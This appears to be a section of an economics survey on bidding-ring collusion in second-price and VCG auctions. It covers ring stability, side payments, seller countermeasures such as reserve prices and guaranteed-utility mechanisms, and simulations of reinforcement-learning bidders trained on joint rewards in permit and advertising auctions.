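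Tight budgets also lower bids without any coordination. Raising budgets from a quarter of the expected value of all 1,000 items to the full value increased revenue by 94 percent of its average under multiplicative pacing and by 72 percent under the controller. Rawat warns that low bids caused by tight budgets can look like collusion in market data, though the two need different remedies.

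## What a shared objective makes optimal in a truthful auction

When bidders share a joint reward, it matters which losing bid a bidder makes, because that bid may set the price another member of the group pays. Bidding its value is still optimal for the member that values the item most, but not for the others.

### The best policy for a ring

Suppose a group of bidders in a second-price auction shares a joint reward. Let $m$ be the highest bid from outside the group. If member $i$ wins, the group's summed profit is

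$$v_i-\max(m,c),$$

where $c$ is the highest bid by any other member. If an outsider wins, the group earns nothing.

The group does best when $c$ is no higher than $m$. It can ensure this without knowing $m$ by having every member except the one with the highest value bid 0. The highest-value member then faces the outsiders in an ordinary second-price auction, where bidding its value is weakly dominant. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, describe rings that follow this policy and note that a ring gains only if it contains the bidders with the two highest values.

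The table shows this for three bidders with values of 10, 8 and 5. Outsiders bid truthfully.

| Ring members | Bids | Price | Ring's summed profit | Gain from the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 8, 5 | 8 | – | – |
| 10 and 8 | 10, 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 and 5 | 10, 8, 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 and 5 | 10, 8, 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The same bidder wins in every row, so the ring's gain comes entirely from the seller.

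The optimal policy isn't unique. In the ring of 10 and 8, the member with a value of 8 can bid anything below 5 without affecting the group's profit, because the outsider sets the price. So a jointly trained bidder that settles on 3 instead of 0 hasn't necessarily failed to learn.

Bidders gain more from belonging to a larger ring. If three bidders draw uniform values between 0 and 1, the price averages 0.5 without a ring, about 0.42 with a ring of two, and 0 with a ring of all three. Each member gains about 0.04 on average in the ring of two and 0.17 in the ring of three. Graham and Marshall prove that, for a given reserve price, a member's expected profit always rises with the size of the ring.

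#### Finding the policy without a central planner

Two separate learners with values of 10 and 8 can reach this policy in small steps from truthful bids. Each time the bidder with value 8 lowers its bid by 1, the price falls by 1 and both rewards rise by 1, until the outsider's bid of 5 sets the price.

They can also get stuck with the lower-value bidder winning. Suppose the bidder with a value of 8 bids 11 and the bidder with a value of 10 bids 0. The pair pays the outsider's bid of 5 and makes a profit of 3, although it could make 5. Neither bidder can improve this alone. If the bidder with a value of 10 bids above 11, the pair pays 11 and loses 1. If the bidder with a value of 8 drops below 5, the outsider wins. But the bidder with a value of 8 gets the same reward for any bid above 5, so its bid may drift. If it drifts down to 6, the bidder with a value of 10 can win at a price of 6 and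 raise the pair's profit to 4.

When values change from round to round, a ring with no outsiders can let its highest-value member win without messages by scaling down all its members' bids. If two members with uniform values each bid 1 percent of their value, the higher-value member still wins, and the price averages 0.003. This works less well on a coarse bid grid, because many values share the same bid. It also fails when a strong outsider would outbid both members. The ring then needs messages or a single agent that sees all the values.

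Scaled-down bids depend on the joint reward. A bidder rewarded only for its own profit would respond to a partner's scaled-down bids by bidding its full value, and it would win nearly every auction while paying almost nothing.

### VCG profits as difference rewards

A truthful VCG bidder's profit is the total value created minus the value the others could have reached without it. This has the same form as the difference reward that reinforcement-learning researchers use to train teams. A difference reward is the team's return minus the return the team would have had if one agent had taken some default action. Garrido-Merchán identifies the VCG payment with a difference reward in which the default action is absence.

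If three bidders have values of 10, 8 and 5, the total value is 10 with the first bidder and 8 without it. Its difference reward is therefore 2, which equals its profit in the auction. Removing either of the other bidders would leave the total at 10, so each gets a difference reward of 0.

Garrido-Merchán proves that replacing a team's common payoff with difference rewards leaves its pure Nash equilibria unchanged. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so it cancels whenever the agent compares two actions. A VCG bidder facing truthful rivals therefore has the same incentives as if it received the total value itself. The runner-up is still indifferent between bidding 8 and bidding 0, because the total value is 10 either way.

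A joint reward equal to the bidders' summed profit gives them a reason to lower the price, because it leaves out the seller's revenue. If the winner values the item at 10, the bidders' summed profit is 10 minus the price. Adding the seller's revenue gives the total value, which is 10 at any price, so training bidders on total value would give them no reason to lower the price.

The subtracted term also lets a ring get around the VCG rule. The first bidder can't change the 8 subtracted from its payoff, but the runner-up can, because that 8 is the runner-up's reported value. Under the rule, a bidder can't gain by misreporting its own value but can still gain if a partner misreports.

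### Losing bidders who win together

A bidding ring without the highest-value bidder gains nothing in a single-item auction, but losing bidders can sometimes collude to win in a VCG auction for several items.

Suppose a large bidder wants two items together and values the pair at 10, while two small bidders want one item each and value it at 3. If everyone bids truthfully, the large bidder wins, because 10 is more than 6, and pays 6. If both small bidders instead bid 10, they win one item each, because their bids total 20. Each small bidder's payment is the best total the others could reach without it, minus the others' total in the chosen allocation. Both totals are 10, so each small bidder pays nothing.

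| Small bidders' bids | Winner | Small bidders' payments | Small bidders' profits | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | Large bidder | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 6 |
| 10 and 3 | Small bidders | 7 and 0 | −4 and 3 | 7 |
| 10 and 10 | Small bidders | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 0 |

Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives an example of this kind with two spectrum licences. Two bidders who would each pay $0.5 billion for a licence, and who would otherwise lose, defeat a bidder who would pay $2 billion for the pair. Unlike an ordinary ring, this collusion wastes value. In the table, the items go to bidders who value them at 6 in total instead of 10.

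The small bidders' joint reward doesn't rise gradually on the way to this outcome. When they win with bids $b$ and $c$ of at most 10, they pay a total of $20-b-c$, so their joint profit is $b+c-14$. If one bids its true value of 3, this is negative whatever the other bids. So when one learner tries high bids while its partner stays truthful, even the joint reward falls.

Suppose both small bidders normally bid 3, and each tries a random whole-number bid from 0 to 10 in 5 percent of rounds. In about 2.6 percent of rounds, one of them tries 8, 9 or 10 while the other bids 3, and the pair loses between 1 and 3. They try a profitable combination in only about one round in 2,300. A single agent that bids for both and experiments at the same rate would try one in about one round in 115, because it changes both bids at once.

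A random opening changes this, because while one small bidder still bids at random, a bid of 10 by the other earns the pair about 1 a round on average, more than any other bid. A truthful bid of 3 loses the pair about 0.7 a round, because the partner sometimes bids enough for both to win at a high price. A long random opening favours truthful bids under individual rewards, but it can lead losing bidders to collude under a joint reward.

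Once both bid 10, neither gains by changing its own bid, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium even if each earns only its own profit. A rule against bidding above one's value would prevent this outcome in this example, but only if the seller knew the bidders' values.

#### When losers can't collude

The example works because the large bidder wants both items or nothing. If it instead valued each item at 5, each small bidder that bid 10 would displace a bid of 5 and pay 5 for an item worth 3. Together they would lose 4.

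Ausubel and Milgrom prove a general version of this. Items are substitutes for a bidder if a rise in the price of one never reduces its demand for another. If items are substitutes for every bidder, no group of losing bidders can profit by changing its bids together. If bidders can have any additive preferences, where a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values, and also some preferences that violate the substitutes condition, then losing bidders can profit this way for some values.

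The same condition rules out profitable shill bidding, in which one bidder enters under several names. If the large bidder wants both items or nothing, a bidder who values one item at 3 and two at 6 could enter under two names, bid 10 under each, and get both items free. This bidder faces the same problem as a single agent trained on the joint reward of two bidders.

The theorem doesn't cover rings that include a winner, and these can still reduce the seller's revenue. With a single item, the substitutes condition holds trivially, but the ring of bidders with values 10 and 8 still lowers the price from 8 to 5.

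### Why a ring of separate owners can hold together

Bidders with separate owners need a reason to keep to the ring's policy. *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) shows that a ring is stable in an open ascending auction but not in a sealed auction where the winner pays its own bid. A ring is also stable in a second-price auction.

In the ring with values of 10 and 8, suppose the outsider bids 5. In a second-price auction, the designated winner bids 10 and pays 5. To win, the other member would have to bid more than 10 and pay 10 for an item it values at 8. In a first-price auction, the ring gains much only if the designated winner bids just above 5, say 5.1. The other member could then bid 5.2, win, and make 2.8. To deter this, the designated winner would have to bid about 8, which would eliminate the ring's gain.

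*Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) reaches a similar conclusion for rings that don't include every bidder. A ring that can't control its members' bids can still eliminate competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one. According to *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1988), the designated winner doesn't need to have the highest value. For example, if a designated winner with a value of 8 bids 11, a member with a value of 10 can't profitably outbid it.

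Unless the winner shares the profit, the ring is only weakly stable in a second-price auction, because the member with a value of 8 earns the same from bidding 0 as from cheating with a bid of 8.

In *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, Marshall and Marx show that the procedures for registering bidders and revealing information in ascending and second-price auctions can prevent some kinds of collusion or unintentionally make them easier.

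### Getting members to reveal their values

A ring also has to find out which member has the highest value. If it let the member with the highest report win and keep the profit, the member with a value of 8 could report 11, win at a price of 5 and make 3.

Graham and Marshall solve this with an auction inside the ring, held before the main one. An outside banker pays every member a fixed sum and collects their reported values. The member with the highest report then bids that amount in the main auction, and the others bid 0. If that member wins, it pays the seller the price. If the ring's second-highest report is above that price, it also pays the banker the difference. For example, if the ring's members have values of 10 and 8 and the outside bid is 5, the winner pays the seller 5 and the banker 3.

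The winner pays 8 in total, the same as without a ring. Each member therefore faces the incentives of a second-price auction, and reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy. The fixed sums split the ring's expected gain equally, so joining is also better than staying out. The banker breaks even on average but loses money whenever the ring gains nothing.

Ring members can still undermine this scheme. Two members can form a smaller ring within the ring and report only the higher of their values, or the designated winner can tell the auctioneer what the others reported. Graham and Marshall interviewed ring members and auctioneers and found that rings within rings occur.

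Programs that receive the same joint reward have no reason to deceive each other about their values. Their owners may still have a reason to lie if they don't share the profits equally. The owner with a value of 8 could enter a value of 11 into its program, just as owners can gain by lying to programs that maximise individual profit.

#### Rings without side payments

A ring has more trouble getting the item to the member who values it most when members can't pay each other. *Collusion enforcement in repeated first-price auctions* (Zhang, 2022) summarises McAfee and McMillan's (1992) results for first-price auctions. A "strong" cartel can enforce side payments and achieves the best possible outcome for its members. A "weak" cartel controls its members' bids but can't make them pay each other, and its best strategy is to have them submit identical bids.

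For two bidders with uniform values and no reserve price, the average combined profit is 1/3 without a cartel. If both bid 0, it rises to 1/2, with a random member winning at a price of 0. A strong cartel earns 2/3 because the member with the higher value wins, also at a price of 0. Two programs with a joint reward and access to both values could also earn 2/3, without having to enforce payments between them.

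### Taking turns in repeated auctions

Ring members who meet repeatedly can compensate each other with wins in future auctions. Under the simplest bid rotation, members win in a fixed order, whatever their current values. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, this earns the ring an average of 1/2 per auction, the same as when they submit identical bids.

In *Bid rotation and collusion in repeated auctions* (Aoyagi, 2003), members improve on this by reporting their values to decide who wins the first auction of each rotation phase, which goes to the member with the higher value. A later paper, *Collusion in repeated auctions*, describes a simple dynamic mechanism that in the limit recovers a third of the gap between fixed rotation and the best possible outcome. In the two-bidder example, that would raise the summed profit from 0.5 to about 0.56.

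Members can do better than rotation even without communicating. In *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (2001, an early version of Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn, 2004), Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz prove this for bidders with independent private values who see only limited information about each auction. Zhang explains that temporarily excluding a member from winning can act as an implicit side payment. Such a ring can't capture all the available profit, though large rings can come close.

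These arrangements work only if members care enough about future profits. Zhang calculates how patient members must be in a first-price auction when they communicate and promise side payments that nobody can enforce. Above one threshold of patience, the ring does as well as a strong cartel, and below a second, lower threshold it gains nothing. Between the two, it can sustain only smaller payments and higher bids.

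The promises can require considerable trust. In one American case that Zhang cites, an electrical contractor won a rigged contract in July 1979 and did not pay the other conspirators until May 1980, after finishing the work.

A joint reward achieves the same cooperation without patience, because a member that gives up an auction receives its share of the reward immediately.

### What sellers can do

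A seller that suspects a ring can raise its reserve price. Graham and Marshall prove that the best reserve price rises with the size of the ring. When the ring includes all $N$ bidders and their values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best reserve is

$$(N+1)^{-1/N},$$

or about 0.58 for two bidders and 0.79 for ten. Without a ring it is 0.5 for any number of bidders.

With two bidders, the reserve of 0.58 earns the seller about 0.38 on average, only slightly less than the 0.42 the seller would earn from competitive bidders with a reserve of 0.5. But at a reserve of 0.58, the item goes unsold in a third of auctions.

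The higher reserve can leave the bidders worse off than if they had never colluded. Each of the two bidders earns about 0.077 on average in the ring, but would earn 0.083 if they competed and the seller kept the lower reserve. Graham and Marshall find the same for three or four bidders with uniform values. The ring still forms in their model because colluding is the bidders' best response to any given reserve price. Zhang finds that in repeated first-price auctions the best reserve price doesn't simply rise with the bidders' patience, because a high reserve can stop a ring from working but also loses the seller some sales.

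#### Guaranteed-utility mechanisms

Another approach makes collusion unprofitable by protecting everyone outside the ring. Ng and colleagues adapt the guaranteed-utility mechanism of Csóka, Liu, Rodivilov and Teytelboym. Each participant has a strategy that guarantees it a minimum expected payoff whatever the others do, and these guaranteed payoffs add up to the highest total that all participants together can achieve.

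Suppose the highest total is 100 and three participants can secure 50, 30 and 20. If the first two collude, the third still gets at least 20 by reporting truthfully. That leaves at most 80 for the colluders, which they could have secured without colluding.

A second-price auction is far from meeting this condition. If three bidders have values of 10, 8 and 5, the total value is 10, but the bidder with the value of 10 can't secure any profit, because a rival might bid more than 10. The seller can't secure any revenue without a reserve price, because everyone might bid 0.

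The guaranteed-utility mechanism makes each participant compensate the others for any change its own report causes in their expected payoffs. Suppose one bidder values an item at 10 or 0 with equal probability, and everyone knows the second values it at 6. The second bidder gets the item half the time, so its expected payoff is 3. If the first bidder reports 10, it gets the item and pays the second 3. If it reports 0, the second gets the item, worth 6 to it, and pays the first 3, so the second bidder ends up with 3 either way.

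This protection depends on good forecasts. If the second bidder valued the item at 8, it would get 3 in one case and 5 in the other, so its payoff would depend on the first bidder's report. Ng and colleagues therefore require both the designer and the participants to know how the environment works, or to learn a good approximation from data. The mechanism's payments also balance among the participants, so it protects a seller only if the seller is a participant. A learning bidder outside the ring can benefit from the guarantee only once it has learned to report truthfully.

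Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, removes the need for the designer to know the probabilities of participants' initial types, but the guaranteed payoffs are lower. In one problem, where a single good is allocated repeatedly and values change over time, the resulting mechanism comes within a factor of 0.872 of the maximum utility.

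## Simulations of bidders trained on a joint reward

A ring in a second-price auction does best when the member with the highest value bids that value and the others bid 0. Ng and colleagues tested whether two Q-learners learn to do something like this when each is rewarded with their combined profit. They changed only the reward between runs, so their results show how much a joint reward adds to what self-interested learners achieve.

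### Two refineries and 15,000 permits

The bidders are two oil refineries, each of which earns $0.20 on a litre of fuel and can produce 100 million litres a day. For the same output, the second refinery emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the first. If pollution cost them nothing, both would run at full capacity and together emit 302,664 tons a day. A regulator limits their combined emissions to 15,000 tons a day. It sells one-ton permits in five second-price auctions, each for a single lot of 3,000 permits.

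The first lot a refinery wins is worth far more to it than the second. With one lot of 3,000 permits, the first refinery can produce 42 million litres, for an operating profit of $8.4 million. A second lot adds only 8 million litres, worth $1.6 million. For the second refinery, the first lot is worth $6.1 million and the second $2.4 million.

Each learner sees how many permits each refinery has won so far and chooses among 170 bids, from 0 to $8.4 million for a lot. It may bid more than the lot is worth. A random draw settles ties. The learners receive an individual reward in some runs and a joint one in others. A third, zero-sum reward gives the winner of a lot its profit and the loser the negative of that profit.

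As a benchmark, Ng and colleagues also calculated the outcome if each refinery always bids the immediate value of the next lot. In the table, the seller's income under the individual and zero-sum rewards is the reported average price multiplied by 15,000.

| How the refineries bid | Combined profit | Seller's income | Price per permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate value of each lot | $8.4m | $11.2m | $750 |
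| Individual reward | about $18m | $1.5m | $100 |
| Joint reward | $19.49m | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-sum reward | – | $8.3m | $550 |

The joint reward worked as well as it could. The first refinery won 9,000 permits and the second 6,000, and no other division of the five lots would be worth more to the pair. The benchmark divides the permits the same way, so the pair's extra profit of about $11 million comes entirely from paying the seller less.

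But the refineries had already earned about 92 percent of the joint maximum when trained on the individual reward. They made around $9 million each, compared with $3.1 million and $5.3 million in the benchmark. Training on the joint reward added only the remaining $1.5 million.

### The policy they learned

In the sample policy that Ng and colleagues give for the joint reward, both refineries bid 0 for the first lot, and a random draw decides who gets it. The winner then bids 0 for the second lot so that the other refinery gets it. The second refinery wins the third lot and the first refinery wins the last two, each time with a bid between $50,000 and $200,000 against a bid of 0. The size of the winning bid doesn't matter, because the winner pays 0.

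Both learners use the permit counts to tell which refinery's turn it is to bid high. Ng and colleagues stress that the learners never communicated, but coordinating this way is less surprising when both receive the same reward, because neither gains by deviating from the shared plan.

The task is also fairly easy. Only 15 combinations of permit holdings can arise before the last lot is sold, so each learner keeps about 2,550 estimates. There is no outside bidder, no reserve price and no uncertainty about values. Even so, the policy is good only in situations the learners met often. If the first refinery somehow won the first four lots, it would still bid $250,000 for the fifth. The second refinery would win that lot and pay $250,000 that the pair could have kept.

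All the runs used the same random seed, and the printed policies come from single runs. They show that two learners can find the best joint policy, but not how often this happens.

### How much of the fall in price is coordination

The $750 benchmark is a poor guide to competitive bidding here, because bidding the immediate value is weakly dominant in a single auction but not in a sequence where winning one lot makes the next less valuable. The price of $100 under the individual reward therefore does not by itself show tacit coordination, even though it is far below the benchmark.

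Suppose the second refinery bids the immediate value of every lot, and the first refinery does the same except that it bids 0 for the first lot. The second refinery then wins that lot, and its next bid falls from $6.1 million to $2.4 million. The first refinery can therefore buy its own most valuable lot for $2.4 million. It still ends up with 9,000 permits, but its profit rises from $3.1 million to about $6.8 million without any cooperation from its rival.

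If both refineries look ahead, each should bid the immediate value of a lot plus or minus the effect of winning it on its later profits. Working backwards from the last lot with the emission curves in the paper gives the refineries profits of about $8.7 million and $7.3 million. The seller earns about $3.4 million, or $230 a permit. On this calculation, foresight alone explains about four fifths of the drop from $750 to $100.

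The rest could be tacit coordination, but it could also arise because the runner-up refinery is, as usual, indifferent among its losing bids, which all lead to the same next state.

### Rewarding a refinery for its rival's losses

Under the zero-sum reward, a learner may do best by bidding more than a lot is worth to it. In one state of the printed policy, the first refinery has 6,000 permits and the second has none. The next lot is worth $1 million to the first refinery and $6.1 million to the second, and both bid $1.9 million. If the first refinery wins the tie, it loses $0.9 million. If it had bid $1.8 million, the second refinery would have won and made $4.3 million, so the first refinery's reward would have been minus $4.3 million.

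For the last lot, winning and losing are equally good at a price halfway between the two values. When the values are $0.6 million and $6.1 million, that price is $3.35 million, and both learners bid $3.4 million. The learners therefore seem to have adapted to their reward quite well, although they no longer bid truthfully.

This competition allocates the permits inefficiently. In the sample run, the first refinery won all five lots, four of them on a random tie-break. The permits were worth about $12.4 million to it, while the best division among the refineries would have been worth $19.49 million. It paid almost $10.9 million, leaving a profit of about $1.6 million.

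### One learner that bids for two advertisers

A single program can also bid for several members of a ring, as an advertising agency does for its clients. Decarolis and colleagues simulated this in GSP auctions. One learner bid for the advertisers with the highest and third-highest values, and its reward was their combined profit. The other advertisers bid independently. The table compares the seller's revenue with and without the agency, for Q-learners and for neural networks.

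| Values per click | Q-learners, independent | Q-learners, agency | Neural networks, independent | Neural networks, agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 9.15 | 10.00 | 10.46 | 7.88 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 98.06 | 94.89 | 90.82 | 83.76 |
| 100, 90, 60, 30 | 403.6 | 362.0 | 344.3 | 329.4 |
| 15, 10, 5 | 884.7 | 887.1 | 827.2 | 803.4 |
| 16, 15, 14 | 52.36 | 52.26 | 37.59 | 34.01 |

With neural networks, the agency lowered revenue in all five auctions, but the individual differences are uncertain. In the five-bidder auction, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for revenue is 77.0 to 90.4 with the agency and 88.5 to 93.2 without it. With Q-learners, revenue fell clearly in two auctions, hardly changed in two, and rose in the three-bidder auction.

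Coordination is difficult for this pair in a GSP auction. In the five-bidder auction, the bid of the agency's lower-value client sets the price for an outsider, the bidder with a value of 4. Lowering that bid helps the agency only if the outsider responds by bidding less, since the outsider's bid sets the price the agency's other client pays for the top slot. In the equilibrium that Decarolis and colleagues use as a benchmark, the lower-value client reduces its bid from 2.3 to 1.8 and the outsider then reduces its bid from 3.15 to 2.9, which saves the other client 0.25 on each of its 20 clicks.

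The Q-learning agency learned only half of this. Its lower-value client bid 1.88 on average, down from 2.45 when that client bid independently. But the outsider's average bid rose from 3.16 to 3.31, so the low bid mainly helped the outsider. With neural networks, the outsider's average bid fell from 2.92 to 2.83. The average bids imply that the agency's top client saved about 1.8 per auction and the outsider about 2.9.

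In a VCG auction with the same click rates, the agency could gain even if the outsider did not change its bid. The top bidder's payment includes five times the third-highest bid, so if everyone else bid truthfully, the lower-value client could bid 2.2 instead of 3, keep its slot and save its partner 4 per auction. Decarolis and colleagues simulated the agency only in GSP auctions, so their results probably understate what a joint learner could gain under VCG.

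#### Why more possible bids can make coordination harder

A learner that bids for two advertisers chooses a pair of bids. With 25 possible bids for each advertiser, there are 625 pairs. In the five-bidder auction, the learner would need a separate estimate for each pair after every possible combination of the five previous bids, or about 6 billion estimates.

Decarolis and colleagues reduced the number of possible bids to 13 for the five-bidder agency runs. That still leaves 169 pairs of bids and about 63 million estimates, of which the learner can update at most 2.4 percent in 1.5 million auctions. Decarolis and colleagues attribute the small effect of the Q-learning agency to this limited coverage.

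The results are consistent with that explanation. The bids were in the right order in only 42 percent of the five-bidder runs with the agency, compared with 93 percent without it. An agency that has hardly tried most of its pairs can easily put its clients in the wrong slots. But the learning rate may also explain some of the difference, because it was 0.2 in the agency runs and 0.5 in the others.

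Each refinery's learner had 170 bids to compare in each state, while a single learner bidding for both refineries would have had 28,900 pairs of bids.

### Identical learners with separate rewards

Two learners with separate rewards can behave as if they shared one when they are exact copies of each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024) give evidence of this from a procurement market in which the lowest price wins. They deliberately left out what they call explicit designs for cooperation, such as shared action spaces and messages, so their results suggest how much coordination to expect without them.

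Each firm chooses between a fair price and a higher, collusive one. With two equal firms and a contract worth 1, each earns 0.25 if both charge the fair price. If only one charges the fair price, it earns 0.5 and the other earns nothing. If both charge the collusive price, each earns 0.25 times the ratio of the collusive price to the fair price, or 0.325 if the collusive price is 30 percent higher. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each firm earns more by charging the fair price, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they collude than if they both charge the fair price.

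A joint reward would remove the dilemma. The firms would earn a total of 0.5 if either or both charged the fair price and 0.65 if both charged the collusive one, so the collusive price would become weakly dominant. But a learner whose partner still charged the fair price would get the same reward from either price, so it would have to wait for its partner to try the collusive one.

With separate rewards, most learners rarely coordinated. The table shows how often two equal firms chose the same price. Two firms choosing at random would both pick the collusive price 25 percent of the time.

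| Learner | Both fair | Both collusive |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72% | 4% |
| ε-greedy | 70% | 3% |
| MAPPO | 52% | 10% |
| Deep Q-network | 37% | 16% |
| UCB | 40% | 58% |

MAPPO adjusts its policy directly in small steps. UCB, like LinUCB, adds a bonus for actions whose rewards are still uncertain. UCB makes no random choices, so two copies with the same history tend to choose the same price. They therefore rarely observe the profit of 0.5 from undercutting, and mostly compare a profit of 0.25 with the higher profit from collusion. Sadoune and colleagues attribute the high rate of coordination to this symmetry.

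The collusion disappears when the firms differ enough. With five UCB firms, all five chose the collusive price 43 percent of the time when the firms were equal, but only 8 percent of the time when they were unequal. Bidders with different values in a second-price auction are unlikely to stay synchronized this way, so a joint reward is a more reliable way to get them to coordinate.

### Joint rewards when advertisers have budgets

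Advertising platforms sometimes train bidding programs on a joint reward for reasons other than lowering prices. A platform may want the ads with the highest value to win, or may worry that its programs bid up each other's costs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a system at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in which each program's reward is its own advertiser's sales plus the total sales of all advertisers. A program that takes sales from other advertisers therefore loses part of its reward.

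When each advertiser has a budget, a joint reward gives bidders a reason to lower the price, because money saved in one auction can buy more impressions later. Whether bids fall depends on whether the bidders still spend their full budgets.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, trained pairs of deep Q-learners in repeated second-price auctions for single impressions, which each bidder valued differently. One pair received individual rewards, and in another pair both learners were rewarded with the total value they won together. At the largest budget tested, the joint reward increased that total from about 57 to 64, averaged over three ways of dividing the budget. But the seller's revenue fell under all three divisions, from 69 to 28, 85 to 26 and 71 to 30.

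The rise in value came from a better allocation. With individual rewards, the bidder with the larger budget bid aggressively and won many impressions that were worth more to the other bidder. With the joint reward, impressions went more often to the bidder that valued them most. The seller lost more than half its revenue, even though nobody had rewarded the bidders for low prices.

An earlier experiment had a different result because the advertisers used up their budgets. Jin, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, replayed three hours of data from Alibaba's Taobao marketplace. They divided the merchants into three groups, assigned one learner to adjust each group's bids, and rewarded the learners for the merchants' sales.

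| Reward | Group 1 sales | Group 2 sales | Group 3 sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids set by hand | 231 | 817 | 4,299 | 5,347 |
| Own group's sales | 1,590 | 4,763 | 11,845 | 18,199 |
| Total sales | 1,185 | 698 | 17,617 | 19,501 |

The joint reward raised total sales by 7 percent, but the second group lost 85 percent of its sales. Individual rewards had already produced about nine tenths of the improvement over the bids merchants had set by hand. The extra 7 percent is also uncertain, because it amounts to 1,302, while the standard deviation over four runs was 757 with individual rewards and 1,144 with the joint one.

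The merchants spent almost their whole budgets in these experiments, so the platform's income could hardly change. The joint reward affected which merchants made the sales and when in the day they spent their money. Purely self-interested groups could compete so hard in the early auctions that many merchants ran out of money. These experiments are weak evidence that joint rewards are harmless to auction sellers, because the learners had little opportunity to hold money back.

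### Assigning the roles in advance

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, build a joint policy into the programs instead of having them discover it. In each round of a repeated second-price auction, only the group member with the highest value bids, as in the best policy for a ring. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) proves a similar result for VCG auctions, where colluders bid either 0 or their true value.

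Guan and colleagues study bidders that aim to win as much total value as possible without paying more than that total. These bidders therefore bid more than their values. This can make coordination backfire, because the one member of the group that still bids may win at a price above its value.

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the highest and second-highest values in the group, and let $d$ be the highest outside bid. Guan and colleagues prove that coordination raises every member's expected profit, whatever overbidding algorithm the group uses, if

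$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(v_2-d,0)-\max(d-v_1,0)\right]\ge 0.$$

The first term is what the group saves when its second-highest member doesn't push up the price. The second is what it could lose by winning against an outside bid above all its values. With four members and an outside bid, all uniform between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ is 1/6, and each member gains at least 1/24 per auction. If $\Delta$ is negative, coordination makes the members worse off under some overbidding algorithms.

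Learning still determines how far each member overbids. In one common family of algorithms, a program raises its bids after a profit and lowers them after a loss. Guan and colleagues prove that, with these algorithms, coordination eventually gives the group at least as much total value as independent bidding, even when $\Delta$ is negative. Coordination also did better in their simulations on synthetic and real data.

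The group can use its savings to shut out other bidders. In the example with four members, the highest value in the group averages 0.8 and the outside bid averages 0.5, so the group could win every auction and still make 0.3 on average. Its programs therefore keep raising their bids. If the outsider bids truthfully, then in about a fifth of auctions the item goes to a group member who values it less than the outsider does. A ring of profit-seeking bidders would let the outsider win those auctions.

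These results assume that members draw their values from the same distribution. Guan and colleagues show that when the distributions differ, the group still gains in total under somewhat stronger conditions, but some members may lose.

### Mixed rewards and learned bid floors

Wen and colleagues tried to keep the better allocation that a joint reward produces without losing so much revenue. Their system, MAAB, divides the total value won among the programs, and gives program $i$ the share

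$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{b_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{b_j/\tau}},$$

where $b_i$ is its bid and $\tau$ controls how much a higher bid increases its share. When $\tau$ is very small, the highest bidder gets nearly everything. When $\tau$ is very large, all programs get nearly equal shares, as under a joint reward.

Suppose two programs value an impression at 1 and 0.8. If they bid nearly the same amount and the first wins, the second gets about 0.5. If the second wins instead, it needs more than 62.5 percent of 0.8 to be better off. With a small $\tau$, it can get that share by bidding a little more, so it competes. With a large $\tau$, it can't, so it lets the first program win. If the second program valued the impression at less than 0.5, it would always do better to let the first win.

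In a simulation with data from Alibaba, the seller's revenue was 79.3 with individual rewards, 74.8 with $\tau=2$ and 57.5 with a fully joint reward. The total value to advertisers was 99.6, 101.2 and 101.9, in the same order. Setting $\tau=2$ gave about 70 percent of the fully joint reward's gain in value with about a fifth of its loss in revenue, although these figures are averages over only three runs.

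#### A second learner that raises the floor

MAAB also gives each bidding program an opponent that sets the program's minimum bid, or floor, for each impression. If the program bids below the floor, both receive a reward of 0. Otherwise, the program receives its share of the total value and the opponent receives the price paid in the auction. The opponent therefore has a reason to raise the floor, but only as long as the program still bids at least that much.

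The floors exist only during training, so unlike a reserve price, they change what the programs learn without changing the rules of the auction. The method works only if the platform trains the programs itself, because an advertiser with its own program would have no reason to add such an opponent.

The table gives the results of longer training, with equal and unequal budgets for three groups of advertisers.

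| Training | Revenue, equal budgets | Total value | Revenue, unequal budgets | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 86.8 | 104.1 | 85.0 | 99.6 |
| Joint reward | 66.9 | 104.3 | 52.9 | 103.0 |
| MAAB | 80.6 | 105.3 | 69.0 | 103.4 |

MAAB recovered about two thirds of the lost revenue with equal budgets and half of it with unequal ones. With equal budgets, a joint reward reduced the platform's revenue but barely benefited advertisers. The benefit was larger with unequal budgets, where self-interested programs with more money could crowd out higher-value ads.

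Wen and colleagues tested the floors separately, with larger budgets. Revenue was 99.6 without floors, 114.3 with a low fixed floor and 134.6 with learned floors, while total value stayed close to 104. A high fixed floor raised revenue to 164.9 but reduced total value to 99.3. The learned floors are better for a platform that cares about its advertisers as well as its income, but a platform that cares only about income would choose the high fixed floor.

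A live test on 1 percent of Taobao's display advertising traffic, from January 30 to February 3, 2021, had a similar result. MAAB increased total value by 4.6 percent and lowered the platform's revenue by 3.9 percent compared with individual rewards. The revenue loss was far smaller than in the two-bidder simulations, but the floors didn't eliminate it.

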